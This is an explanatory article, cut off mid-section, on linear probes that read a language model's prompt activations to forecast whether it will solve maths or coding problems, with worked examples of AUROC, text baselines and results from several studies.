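# Predicting from prompt activations whether a language model will solve a problem or follow an instruction

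## What is a prompt-activation probe, and how is one built?

A prompt-activation probe is a small statistical model that predicts something about a language model's answer before the language model has written any of it. Its input is a set of activations, which are numbers the language model computes while processing the prompt. The probe might predict whether the answer to a maths problem will be correct, how long the reasoning before the answer will be, or whether the answer will follow an instruction such as a word limit. It is usually a weighted sum of a few thousand activations, and the language model stays unchanged.

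Such a forecast could help people save money on computing by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. It also interests people who study what models represent about their own abilities. The work requires access to a model's internals, so most of the research uses open-weight models, which anyone can download, and mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a similar probe on proprietary models in 2022, but they released no code for repeating the work, according to *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025).

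### Between the prompt and the first token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Take GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before its answer) that turns up in much of the evidence. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its vocabulary has 201,088 tokens. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, here a list of 2,880 numbers, and passes the vectors through 24 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other token positions, and then a feed-forward step transforms what has accumulated at each position. Neither step overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as a plain sum:

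new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then samples the first token of the answer from those probabilities. Prompt activations are all the activations computed before that token is sampled. For GPT-OSS-20B, they consist of 24 vectors, or 69,120 numbers in total, at each position in the prompt.

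Most probes read the vector at the last prompt token, or very close to it, for two reasons. First, attention in these models runs only backwards, so the vector at the third word of a question contains no information from the fourth, while the vector at the last token can draw on the whole prompt. Second, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out that the model produces its next token from this last vector.

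But the last prompt token is usually a formatting token that follows the question mark. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with control tokens marking who is speaking. After the user's text, the chat template adds tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Qwen2.5 models use five of these tokens: an end marker, a line break, a start marker, the word "assistant" and another line break. GPT-OSS uses three, and the DeepSeek-R1 template ends with a tag that opens the model's reasoning.

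These tokens are the same for every question, so the vector at each of their positions starts out the same too. Any difference in later layers must come from attention to the earlier text, which includes settings as well as the question. For example, a line in the system prompt such as "Reasoning: low" sets GPT-OSS's reasoning effort, so one maths problem at three effort settings makes three different prompts, each with its own activations.

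### Building one probe

The method below follows Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, who built probes for several small models on maths and coding problems.

The first step, which took the most compute, was to sample several answers to each problem in a dataset, with five per problem from GPT-OSS-20B and up to 50 from the smaller Qwen models. A program then extracted the final answer from each response and compared it with the reference answer. This gave each problem a label, such as 1 for solved and 0 for failed.

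Next, they stored the residual-stream vector at every layer for every closing token. This takes little compute, since a single pass over the prompt produces all of these vectors.

Then they fitted a regression from vector to label. For a yes-or-no label they used logistic regression, which turns a vector h into a probability of success p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the weighted sum. A large positive sum pushes p towards 1 and a large negative sum pushes it towards 0. (The textbook version, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives in a review of interpretability methods, also adds a constant to the sum. Lugoloobi and colleagues left it out.) Fitting means searching for the w that makes this quantity smallest:

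average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

The bracketed term, where y is the label, penalizes confident wrong forecasts. The last term penalizes large weights to reduce overfitting. The training set from AIME, a hard American maths competition, had 598 problems, while a GPT-OSS-20B vector has 2,880 entries, each with its own weight. With that many more weights than examples, some choice of w will almost always separate the solved problems from the failed ones perfectly, but it may be worthless on a new problem. The number α sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. When the label is a number instead of a yes or no, ridge regression does the same job with squared errors.

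The best layer and token aren't known in advance, so the team trained a separate probe for every combination of layer, closing token and penalty strength, with eight strengths from 0.001 to 10,000. For GPT-OSS-20B, that makes 24 × 3 × 8 = 576 probes for a single dataset and label. They kept the probe that did best on validation problems, a fifth of the original training set held out from fitting. The body of the paper describes five-fold cross-validation instead, but the dataset sizes in its appendix are consistent with a single held-out fifth. The best layer and token varied considerably. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the best probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B read layer 21 at the marker that ends the user's message, while the best one for GPT-OSS-20B at low effort read layer 17 at the last token.

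For yes-or-no labels, Platt scaling also adjusts the forecasts by fitting an S-shaped curve on the validation data, so that the model solves about 70% of the problems with a forecast of 0.7. The selected probe was then run once on the test problems.

Using the test set only once matters because the best of 576 candidates wins partly by luck, which inflates its validation score. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the winning probe scored 0.921 on validation and 0.629 on the test set, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

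With a small dataset, a probe's test score can depend heavily on which problems are set aside for testing. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, had only 444 programming tasks, so repeated the whole procedure 50 times, each time testing on a different random fifth. The probe used the activations at the last prompt token in one of the top eight layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, compressed from 2,560 numbers to fewer dimensions. Within each repetition, Di Cicco chose the layer and the penalty using only the training tasks, a procedure called nested cross-validation. Picking the layer with the best test score would have leaked the test answers into the design of the probe, though the leak would probably have been small here because the eight layers scored almost the same. The resulting margin of error, ±0.008, measures how much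 the score varies between splits of the same 444 tasks, so it gives little indication of how the probe would do on 444 other tasks.

A probe that passes its test shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the language model uses it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read the nesting depth of brackets from the activations, yet removing that information had almost no effect on the models' performance.

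### A simpler probe: the difference of means

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues skipped the regression. They sorted the stored vectors into two piles, one for questions the model went on to answer correctly and one for questions it got wrong, and averaged each pile. The probe is the arrow from one average to the other:

w = μ(correct) − μ(wrong)

To score a new question, they took its vector h, subtracted the midpoint μ between the two averages, and measured how far the result lies along the arrow:

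score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Suppose vectors have only two entries, and the average is (4, 1) for correct answers and (2, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0), the midpoint is (3, 1), and a new question at (3.5, 7) scores 0.5, slightly on the "correct" side. The second entry does not affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

This method has no penalty to tune, so the only remaining choice is the layer, which the team picked using 10,000 trivia questions that they then set aside. The method also needs little data, and about 160 labelled questions gave robust results on trivia. But it is crude. If two entries of the vector carry the same signal, the difference of means counts it twice, and it gives full weight to an entry whose average differs between successes and failures even when that entry is very noisy. Logistic regression can correct for both problems, given enough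 examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues accepted these limitations because they wanted to test whether one straight direction in the activations separates success from failure, and a more complex classifier would have made the result harder to interpret.

### What counts as success

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as solving a problem, and Lugoloobi and colleagues used four labels.

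The success rate is the share of sampled answers that are correct. The greedy label comes from a single run in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Majority-of-k checks whether the most common answer among k samples is right. Pass-at-k counts the problem as solved if at least one of the k samples is right.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and five samples give 12, 15, 12, 15 and 15. The success rate is 2/5, or 0.4. The majority-of-5 label is failure because the most common answer is 15, while the pass-at-5 label is success because at least one sample is correct. The greedy label comes from a separate sixth run, which could be right or wrong. If two of the wrong answers change, so that the samples are 12, 15, 12, 9 and 20, the success rate is still 0.4, but the most common answer is now 12 and the majority-of-5 label becomes success. The majority label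 depends on whether the model's wrong answers agree with one another, which the success rate doesn't measure.

Pass-at-k is by far the most forgiving label. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). Lugoloobi and colleagues used pass-at-k for code, where majority voting makes little sense because two programs are rarely identical. A probe's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which label it predicts.

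The number of samples also affects how accurately a model's success rate on a problem can be estimated. If the true rate is 0.5, an estimate from five samples will typically be off by about 0.22, and one from 50 samples by about 0.07. No probe can predict this sampling noise, so it limits how high any probe can score. The limit is lower for GPT-OSS-20B, which has five samples per problem, than for the Qwen models, which have 50.

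### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no labels, the usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen solved problem a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Medicine uses the same measure for diagnostic tests, and *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it the same way, with a diseased person and a healthy one.

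Take six problems, listed by the probe's score:

| Problem | Probe's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | solved |
| B | 0.81 | solved |
| C | 0.64 | failed |
| D | 0.55 | solved |
| E | 0.30 | failed |
| F | 0.12 | failed |

Three solved and three failed problems make nine pairs. A outranks all three failures, and so does B. D outranks E and F but loses to C. That is eight pairs out of nine, so the AUROC is 0.89. (A tie would count as half.)

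The AUROC is calculated without a cut-off between "will solve" and "will fail", which makes it convenient for comparing probes but also means it doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. If every score in the table were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but the forecast for problem A, which the probe ranked as the most likely success, would fall to 46%. A router that weighs the chance of success against the price of an answer needs accurate probabilities, which is why the scores are Platt-scaled.

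The AUROC is also unstable when one outcome is rare. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B solved 28 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The two failures form only 56 pairs with the solved problems, so moving one failure from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.5.

Success rates are numbers and not yes-or-no outcomes, so they need a different score. The Spearman correlation compares two rankings: 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. With n problems and no ties it equals

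1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five problems rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by the model's true success rate, and the probe ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four problems are one place off, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Spearman correlation and AUROC do not convert into each other, and a value of 0.5 is a moderate Spearman correlation but an AUROC no better than chance.

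### Why a probe needs a text baseline

A probe can score well just by recognizing the type of question. If a model is good at algebra and bad at geometry, a classifier can predict its results fairly well by telling the two apart, which takes only the words of the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) make this point about factual questions in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. The activations after a prompt mix information about the question, such as its topic and format, with information about the model, such as whether it has the needed fact. In one dataset they examined, Llama-3-8B got nearly everything right in some subject areas and nearly everything wrong in others, so the subject alone was enough to predict most of its results. Question format can also help a probe predict success, because guessing on a question with two options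 is right half the time.

The remedy is to train a second predictor on the text alone, using the same labels and test problems, and measure how much better the probe does. Seo and colleagues subtract the text predictor's score from the probe's and treat the difference as the model's own contribution. This assumes that the two kinds of information add up, which is a rough approximation, but the comparison is essential. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best predictor built from prompt features, which was within the noise.

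The simplest text baseline is prompt length. Lugoloobi and colleagues count the words in the prompt and fit a regression on that count. In Di Cicco's coding tasks, prompt length alone reached an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco also tried removing length from the activations by predicting each of the 2,560 values from prompt length and keeping only the remainder. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.039 but stayed far above the length baseline. This rules out at least the linear effect of length as the main explanation for the probe's performance, but information about topic and wording remains in the activations.

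Lugoloobi and colleagues also use TF-IDF, which represents a prompt by the words in it. A word gets more weight the more often it occurs in that prompt and the fewer other prompts contain it, so "hypotenuse" gets more weight than "find". A regression on these weights can learn that the model fails at geometry. But TF-IDF doesn't record word order, so the regression cannot distinguish an easy triangle problem from a hard one with the same vocabulary.

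A probe that beats TF-IDF might therefore do so only because it uses a better representation of the question's meaning. The strongest baseline tests this possibility by using a second neural network to represent the text. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran each question through an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into 3,072 numbers that capture its meaning, and trained classifiers on those numbers to predict whether the other model would succeed. The embedding model has no access to the internals of the model under study, so it can supply only information from the question. On the trivia questions that provided the training data, one of these classifiers slightly outperformed the probe. The probe did better only when the team tested both on other kinds of factual question.

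## How well do probes forecast success on maths and coding problems?

On MATH, the largest of the maths test sets, good probes reach an AUROC of about 0.84. A classifier that uses only the words of each problem reaches about 0.76, which is roughly three-quarters of the probes' improvement over guessing (0.5). Both figures come from Lugoloobi and colleagues, who tested seven small open-weight models on maths and code. Their other results range from worse than guessing to a perfect 1. Much of that spread comes from differences in the size of the test sets and in how well a problem's wording predicts success.

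### School and competition maths

The team trained on 6,000 MATH problems, validated on 1,500 and tested on 5,000. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the corresponding splits were 4,784, 1,195 and 1,319. The table gives test AUROCs for two maths models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Dataset | Model | Label | Probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | greedy | 0.837 | 0.762 | 0.70 |
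| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | majority-of-5 | 0.838 | 0.771 | 0.70 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | greedy | 0.827 | 0.760 | 0.70 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | majority-of-5 | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | greedy | 0.762 | 0.581 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | majority-of-5 | 0.717 | 0.582 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | greedy | 0.778 | 0.537 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | majority-of-5 | 0.784 | 0.568 | 0.59 |

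On MATH, the probe consistently scores 0.07 or 0.08 higher than TF-IDF. GPT-OSS-20B is a much stronger model, solving 87% to 92% of these problems depending on its effort setting, but the results are nearly the same, at about 0.85 for the probe and 0.78 for TF-IDF.

The probes score lower on GSM8K than on MATH, at 0.72 to 0.78, but the text baselines fall much further. TF-IDF does little better than guessing, and counting the words in a problem beats it. This is likely because MATH covers many topics, so a word like "polynomial" reveals the type of problem, while GSM8K consists mostly of short stories about everyday subjects such as shopping and wages, whose vocabulary is little help in predicting which ones a model will fail. The GSM8K result is therefore better evidence than the higher MATH score that the activations contain something beyond the topic. A stronger text model might still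 match the probes, because neither of these baselines can follow the steps of a problem.

MATH also comes with a human difficulty level and a topic label for each problem, which Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't give to their text baselines. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, trained a classifier on both labels, five simple counts (such as characters and mathematical operators) and the identity of the model answering. It predicted whether two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, would solve MATH problems and reached an AUROC of 0.83. That would match the activation probes, but the comparison is loose because Bulut's test set had only 17 problems and the model's identity may account for part of the score. For Ministral-3 alone, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73, depending on the definition of success. But Bulut had deliberately picked problems of intermediate difficulty,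 which are harder to forecast than a mix of easy and hard ones. It therefore remains unclear how much of the probe's lead on MATH would remain if the text baseline included the difficulty level.

Several hundred training problems can be enough for a probe. For AMC, a contest for American secondary-school students, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on 640 problems and tested on 2,975. The probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 0.848, as high as on MATH. The probe for GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort reached 0.793, compared with 0.692 for TF-IDF.

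How a model was trained also seems to affect the probe's score. The team compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which share one architecture. On MATH, the probe scored 0.769 for the base model, which has only learned to continue text. It scored 0.838 for the version trained to follow instructions, 0.846 for the maths version and 0.739 for a version that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. These models differ both in their activations and in which problems they fail, so the comparison can't show which difference affects the score.

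### The trouble with AIME 2025

AIME 2025, the team's hardest maths test, has only 30 problems, and the Qwen models solve very few of them. This leaves few pairs of solved and failed problems from which to calculate an AUROC. On MATH, the greedy answers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B give about five million such pairs. On AIME 2025, the same model solved two problems, which gives 2 × 28 = 56 pairs. The probe's impressive-looking AUROC of 0.911 comes from ranking 51 of those 56 pairs correctly.

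Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but any single set of them will miss 0.5 by some amount. With s solved and f failed problems, the typical miss (the standard deviation) is

√((s + f + 1) / (12 × s × f))

This comes to 0.01 for MATH and 0.21 for AIME 2025 with two solved problems. A random ranking would match or beat the probe's 0.911 about 3% of the time. So the probe's score is probably not just luck, but it could easily have been 0.75 or 1 if the model had solved two other problems.

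This matters more because Lugoloobi and colleagues average MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025 with equal weight, so AIME's 30 problems count as much as MATH's 5,000. The table shows the effect for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Label | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.837 | 0.762 | 0.911 | 0.84 |
| Majority-of-5 | 0.838 | 0.717 | 0.712 | 0.76 |

The team conclude from averages like these that greedy success is generally easier to forecast than majority success, probably because a single deterministic run is a less noisy target. That idea is reasonable, but the data barely support it. The scores for the two labels are the same on MATH. About four-fifths of the gap between the averages comes from AIME, and the rest comes from GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the score is slightly higher for majority success (0.80) than for greedy success (0.79).

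For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, by contrast, the average AUROC is much higher with majority voting (0.85) than with greedy decoding (0.68). The team suggest that voting helps a weak model with problems that are marginally difficult for it, and that this makes its success easier to predict. But the model solved none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems with greedy decoding, and AUROC can't be calculated without at least one success, so the greedy average can't include a real AIME score. With majority voting the model solved one problem, and the AIME score of 0.931 means only that the probe ranked that problem third.

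The text baselines are just as erratic. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved three of the 30 problems, TF-IDF scored 0.840 with the majority label and the probe scored 0.765. Elsewhere in the paper, the probe's AIME score for the same model is 0.679, a difference of seven pairs out of 81. These numbers can't establish whether activations beat text on very hard problems. The MATH and GSM8K columns are a much better guide to how well the probes work.

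### Coding problems

For code, Lugoloobi and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems with tests that check each program. They trained on 458 problems and tested on 341, split by date to reduce the risk that a model had seen the test problems in training. A problem counted as solved if at least one of five programs passed (pass-at-5).

| Model | Problems solved | Probe | TF-IDF | Length |
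|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 77% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The probe's score of 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B is the highest in the study outside AIME, but TF-IDF achieves most of that performance. For the DeepSeek model, TF-IDF does slightly better than the probe. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from several contest sites, each with its own style, so a classifier might learn to recognize the sites with easier problems. The team did not test this explanation.

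The gaps are also small compared with the noise. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved only about 48 of the 341 test problems. With so few successes, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a lead of 0.05 is suggestive at best. The training set is also small, which may explain why replacing the linear probe for this model with a small neural network lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.56. But the same change made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (0.90 and 0.89).

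Di Cicco also used LiveCodeBench and found an AUROC of 0.881 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which solved 178 of 444 tasks at the first attempt. Removing the linear effect of prompt length lowered this only to 0.842. But Di Cicco did not test a wording baseline such as TF-IDF, which reached 0.83 to 0.86 for three of the four models in the table. Those were different models with a more generous definition of success, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but wording could still account for most of the 0.881.

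Di Cicco's experiment also limited the model to 1,024 tokens per attempt, so a correct program that needed more space would have failed. The probe may partly have been predicting which tasks need long answers.

### Does a probe for one dataset work on another?

If a probe only learned which topics in its training set were hard, it should do badly on a different kind of problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by training a probe on one maths dataset and running it on the others. These are the results for MATH and GSM8K:

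| Model | MATH: trained on MATH | MATH: trained on GSM8K | GSM8K: trained on GSM8K | GSM8K: trained on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.844 | 0.796 | 0.762 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.758 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.720 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.739 | 0.589 | 0.640 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.845 | 0.662 | 0.761 | 0.710 |

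For the three ordinary Qwen models, the probes transfer well, with scores dropping by only 0.03 to 0.08. The most striking result is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose GSM8K probe scored 0.794 on MATH without training on any competition problems, while TF-IDF scored 0.761 after training on 6,000 MATH problems. Topic is unlikely to explain much of this, because GSM8K contains almost nothing on most MATH topics. Length might explain some of it, since word count alone scores 0.68 to 0.70 on MATH and longer problems may be harder in both datasets.

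Probes transfer worse between datasets on the two reasoning models. For the DeepSeek model, a probe trained on MATH performs close to chance on GSM8K. For GPT-OSS-20B, the MATH probe does fairly well on GSM8K, but the GSM8K probe loses 0.18 on MATH. At medium effort, the MATH probe scores 0.725 on GSM8K, compared with 0.629 for the GSM8K probe. GPT-OSS-20B fails only 7% of GSM8K problems at this setting, so a probe trained on them has few failures to learn from. MATH may be better training data because its problems vary more in difficulty.

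Probes trained on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 also transfer to other maths benchmarks to some extent. The one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.745 on MATH and 0.640 on GSM8K. Results for transfer to AIME again depend on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The GSM8K probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.000 there by ranking the only solved problem first. The team did not test whether a maths probe works on code.

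### Two other models on exam and olympiad questions

Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, asked the same question about Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They took problems from AQuA (multiple-choice algebra questions), cn-k12 (exercises from Chinese schools, translated into English) and a collection of olympiad problems. Each model attempted each problem once, reasoning step by step with greedy decoding.

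Two models and three problem sources gave six datasets. For each, the team selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, so that guessing would score 50%. Before this balancing, Llama solved 62% of the AQuA problems, 28% of cn-k12 and 22% of the olympiad problems. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers that read the activations at the last prompt token. For a text baseline, the team trained a similar network on the output of BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018.

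| Model | Source | Probe accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | cn-k12 | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B | cn-k12 | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 71.8% | 68.8% |

Accuracy can be roughly converted to AUROC by assuming that the scores of successes and failures form two bell curves of equal width. An accuracy of 76.4% then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, and 60% to about 0.64. By this estimate, the best result is about as good as the probes on MATH, and the worst is well below those on GSM8K.

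The probe beat BERT in all six cases, by 4.3 points on average. An accuracy measured on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the smaller leads, such as 1.6 points for Mistral on cn-k12, could be chance. The consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single lead. For Llama, the whole advantage came from identifying failures. On the olympiad problems, the probe identified 388 of the 474 failures and BERT identified 315, while BERT identified slightly more of the successes.

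Two choices make the results look better than they should. The team trained a separate probe on each of 33 sets of activations per model and seem to have picked the best by its accuracy on the test set, a leak that Di Cicco's nested procedure avoids. BERT is also a weak baseline by current standards, and a modern embedding model might close some of the gap with the probes.

The AQuA test set for Llama was slightly unbalanced, which makes the probe's 60.0% accuracy less impressive. The team balanced the dataset using GPT-4o mini's marks, but human graders then marked the test set again and disagreed with GPT-4o mini on 9% of the answers. By their marking, 563 of the 1,000 answers were correct, so forecasting success every time would have scored 56.3%. That is higher than BERT's score and only 3.7 points below the probe's. For Mistral, GPT-4o mini did all the marking, so those labels probably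 contain more errors.

Finally, the models had to stop after 512 tokens. Llama's answers to olympiad problems averaged 402 tokens, so many probably hit the limit, and an unfinished answer usually has no final result to mark. The probe did best on these problems, but part of its success may have come from predicting whether the answer would fit within the limit.

### Larger models and expert-level questions

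The models discussed so far have at most about 20 billion parameters. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) studied nine models with up to about 120 billion. They ran the models at their highest reasoning effort on 14,469 questions from LiveCodeBench, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in the sciences, humanities and other fields) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts). They held out 15% of the questions for testing.

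The nine models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose activations outsiders can't read. The NVIDIA team therefore fed each question to an open model and used that model's prompt activations to forecast whether another model would succeed. The table compares this method with using each model's own activations and with the text classifier that had the best average over the nine models in the team's tests.

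| Model to forecast | Its own activations | Activations of Qwen3.5-122B | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.826 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.811 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.804 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not available | 0.864 | 0.823 |
| GPT-5.4 | not available | 0.852 | 0.781 |

Prompt activations still forecast success in models six times the size of GPT-OSS-20B. But in the second column of scores, Qwen3.5-122B forecasts GPT-OSS-120B's success clearly better than GPT-OSS-120B's own activations do. Qwen3.5-122B receives only the question, so it serves as a very large text baseline for every model except itself. Most of what these probes pick up is therefore probably information about the question that any capable model could extract, with little that is private to the model answering it.

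The scores are also hard to compare with those on MATH, because the NVIDIA team pooled three benchmarks of very different difficulty. When their system chose a model for each question, it correctly answered 89% of the humanities and social science questions in MMLU-Pro, but only 44% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A probe can score well on such a mixture just by detecting which benchmark a question comes from.

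One of their tests removes this shortcut by leaving Humanity's Last Exam out of the training data and evaluating only on 1,225 of its questions. Their full system, which combines activations from several models, had an average AUROC of 0.637, compared with 0.882 on the mixture. The text classifiers scored at most 0.554. The system had to rank questions within a single benchmark and also hadn't been trained on that benchmark, so the test can't show which change lowered the score more. The result suggests that 0.88 is far too high an estimate for a new set of uniformly hard questions. Science questions were only one part of the mixture, so these scores don't show how well probes work on science alone.

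None of these studies covers the strongest models of December 2026. Newer models have overtaken Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and even for those two the forecasts came from another model's activations. The studies also did not test whether a leading closed model's prompt activations forecast its own success on hard problems.

### Agents

Forecasting an agent's success from the prompt is a further gap. An agent works through a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running tests until it has fixed a bug. A failed run can be expensive, so an early forecast would be useful, but the closest studies use activations from later in the run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, used activations from after the agent's first turn at the earliest. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*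 (2026) describes probes that read a coding agent's activations during a run and forecast the outcome of its edits up to 25 steps ahead.

Some forecasts use text alone and are made before the agent starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a classifier on the bug report's TF-IDF weights and the software project's name. It reached an AUROC of only 0.598 on about 80,000 runs by three Llama-3 models, and 0.616 on about 67,000 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B. They also cite Ge and colleagues, who reached 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using the problem statement alone, and 0.841 with other features of the task.

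In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a difficulty score for each software issue separates failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.92, although it uses no information about what the agent does. A prompt probe would have plenty of room to improve on this.

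## What can a forecast made before the first token not know?

A probe on the prompt makes its forecast before the model samples any of its answer, so at best it could give each problem's exact probability of success. Even those probabilities would rarely give an AUROC of 1, because which attempts succeed also depends on chance in the sampling.

### The ceiling set by chance

Suppose that half the problems in a test are easy for a model, with a success probability of 0.9, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.1. The model attempts each problem once, and a perfect forecaster scores every problem with its true probability. On average, 90% of the successes then come from easy problems and 90% of the failures from hard ones. A randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure can combine in four ways:

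| Success from | Failure from | Share of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy problem | hard problem | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 |
| easy problem | easy problem | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | ½ (tie) |
| hard problem | hard problem | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | ½ (tie) |
| hard problem | easy problem | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.90. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the shares become 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, and the AUROC falls to 0.60. The forecaster is still perfect, but the outcomes now depend mostly on luck. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves that no ranking has a higher AUROC than the ranking by true success probability. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest possible AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

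Majority voting raises the ceiling by averaging out some of the luck. Take the 0.6 problems again and assume that each has only two possible answers, so that the right one wins the vote when at least three of five samples give it. The chance of this is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

By symmetry, the vote succeeds on the 0.4 problems about 32% of the time. The majority-of-5 labels therefore behave like single attempts with probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32, and the ceiling rises from 0.60 to 0.68. For the 0.9 and 0.1 problems it rises from 0.90 to 0.99. A probe can thus score higher on majority labels without having learned anything more about the problems. (Most maths problems have many possible wrong answers, which changes the arithmetic.)

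When labels come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the prompt fixes the outcome, so the ceiling on a forecast's score is 1. But reaching that ceiling could require working out the model's whole answer in advance.

Bulut provides a good estimate of the ceiling on real problems for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using a public collection of 256 sampled answers to each of 128 MATH problems. Scoring each answer by the success rate of the other 255 answers to the same problem, which is close to the true probability, gave an AUROC of 0.981. The same method gave 0.917 for Llama-3.3-70B on GPQA-diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues' prompt probe for the same DeepSeek model reached only 0.739 on MATH. Their test problems and labels were different, but the gap is so large that sampling luck probably explains little of it.

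### Ranking problems and ranking attempts

Every attempt at a problem starts from the same prompt activations, because the attempts differ only in the tokens the model samples afterwards. A prompt probe therefore gives all of them the same score. Bulut works out the consequence by separating the pairs of successes and failures that come from one problem from the pairs that come from two:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

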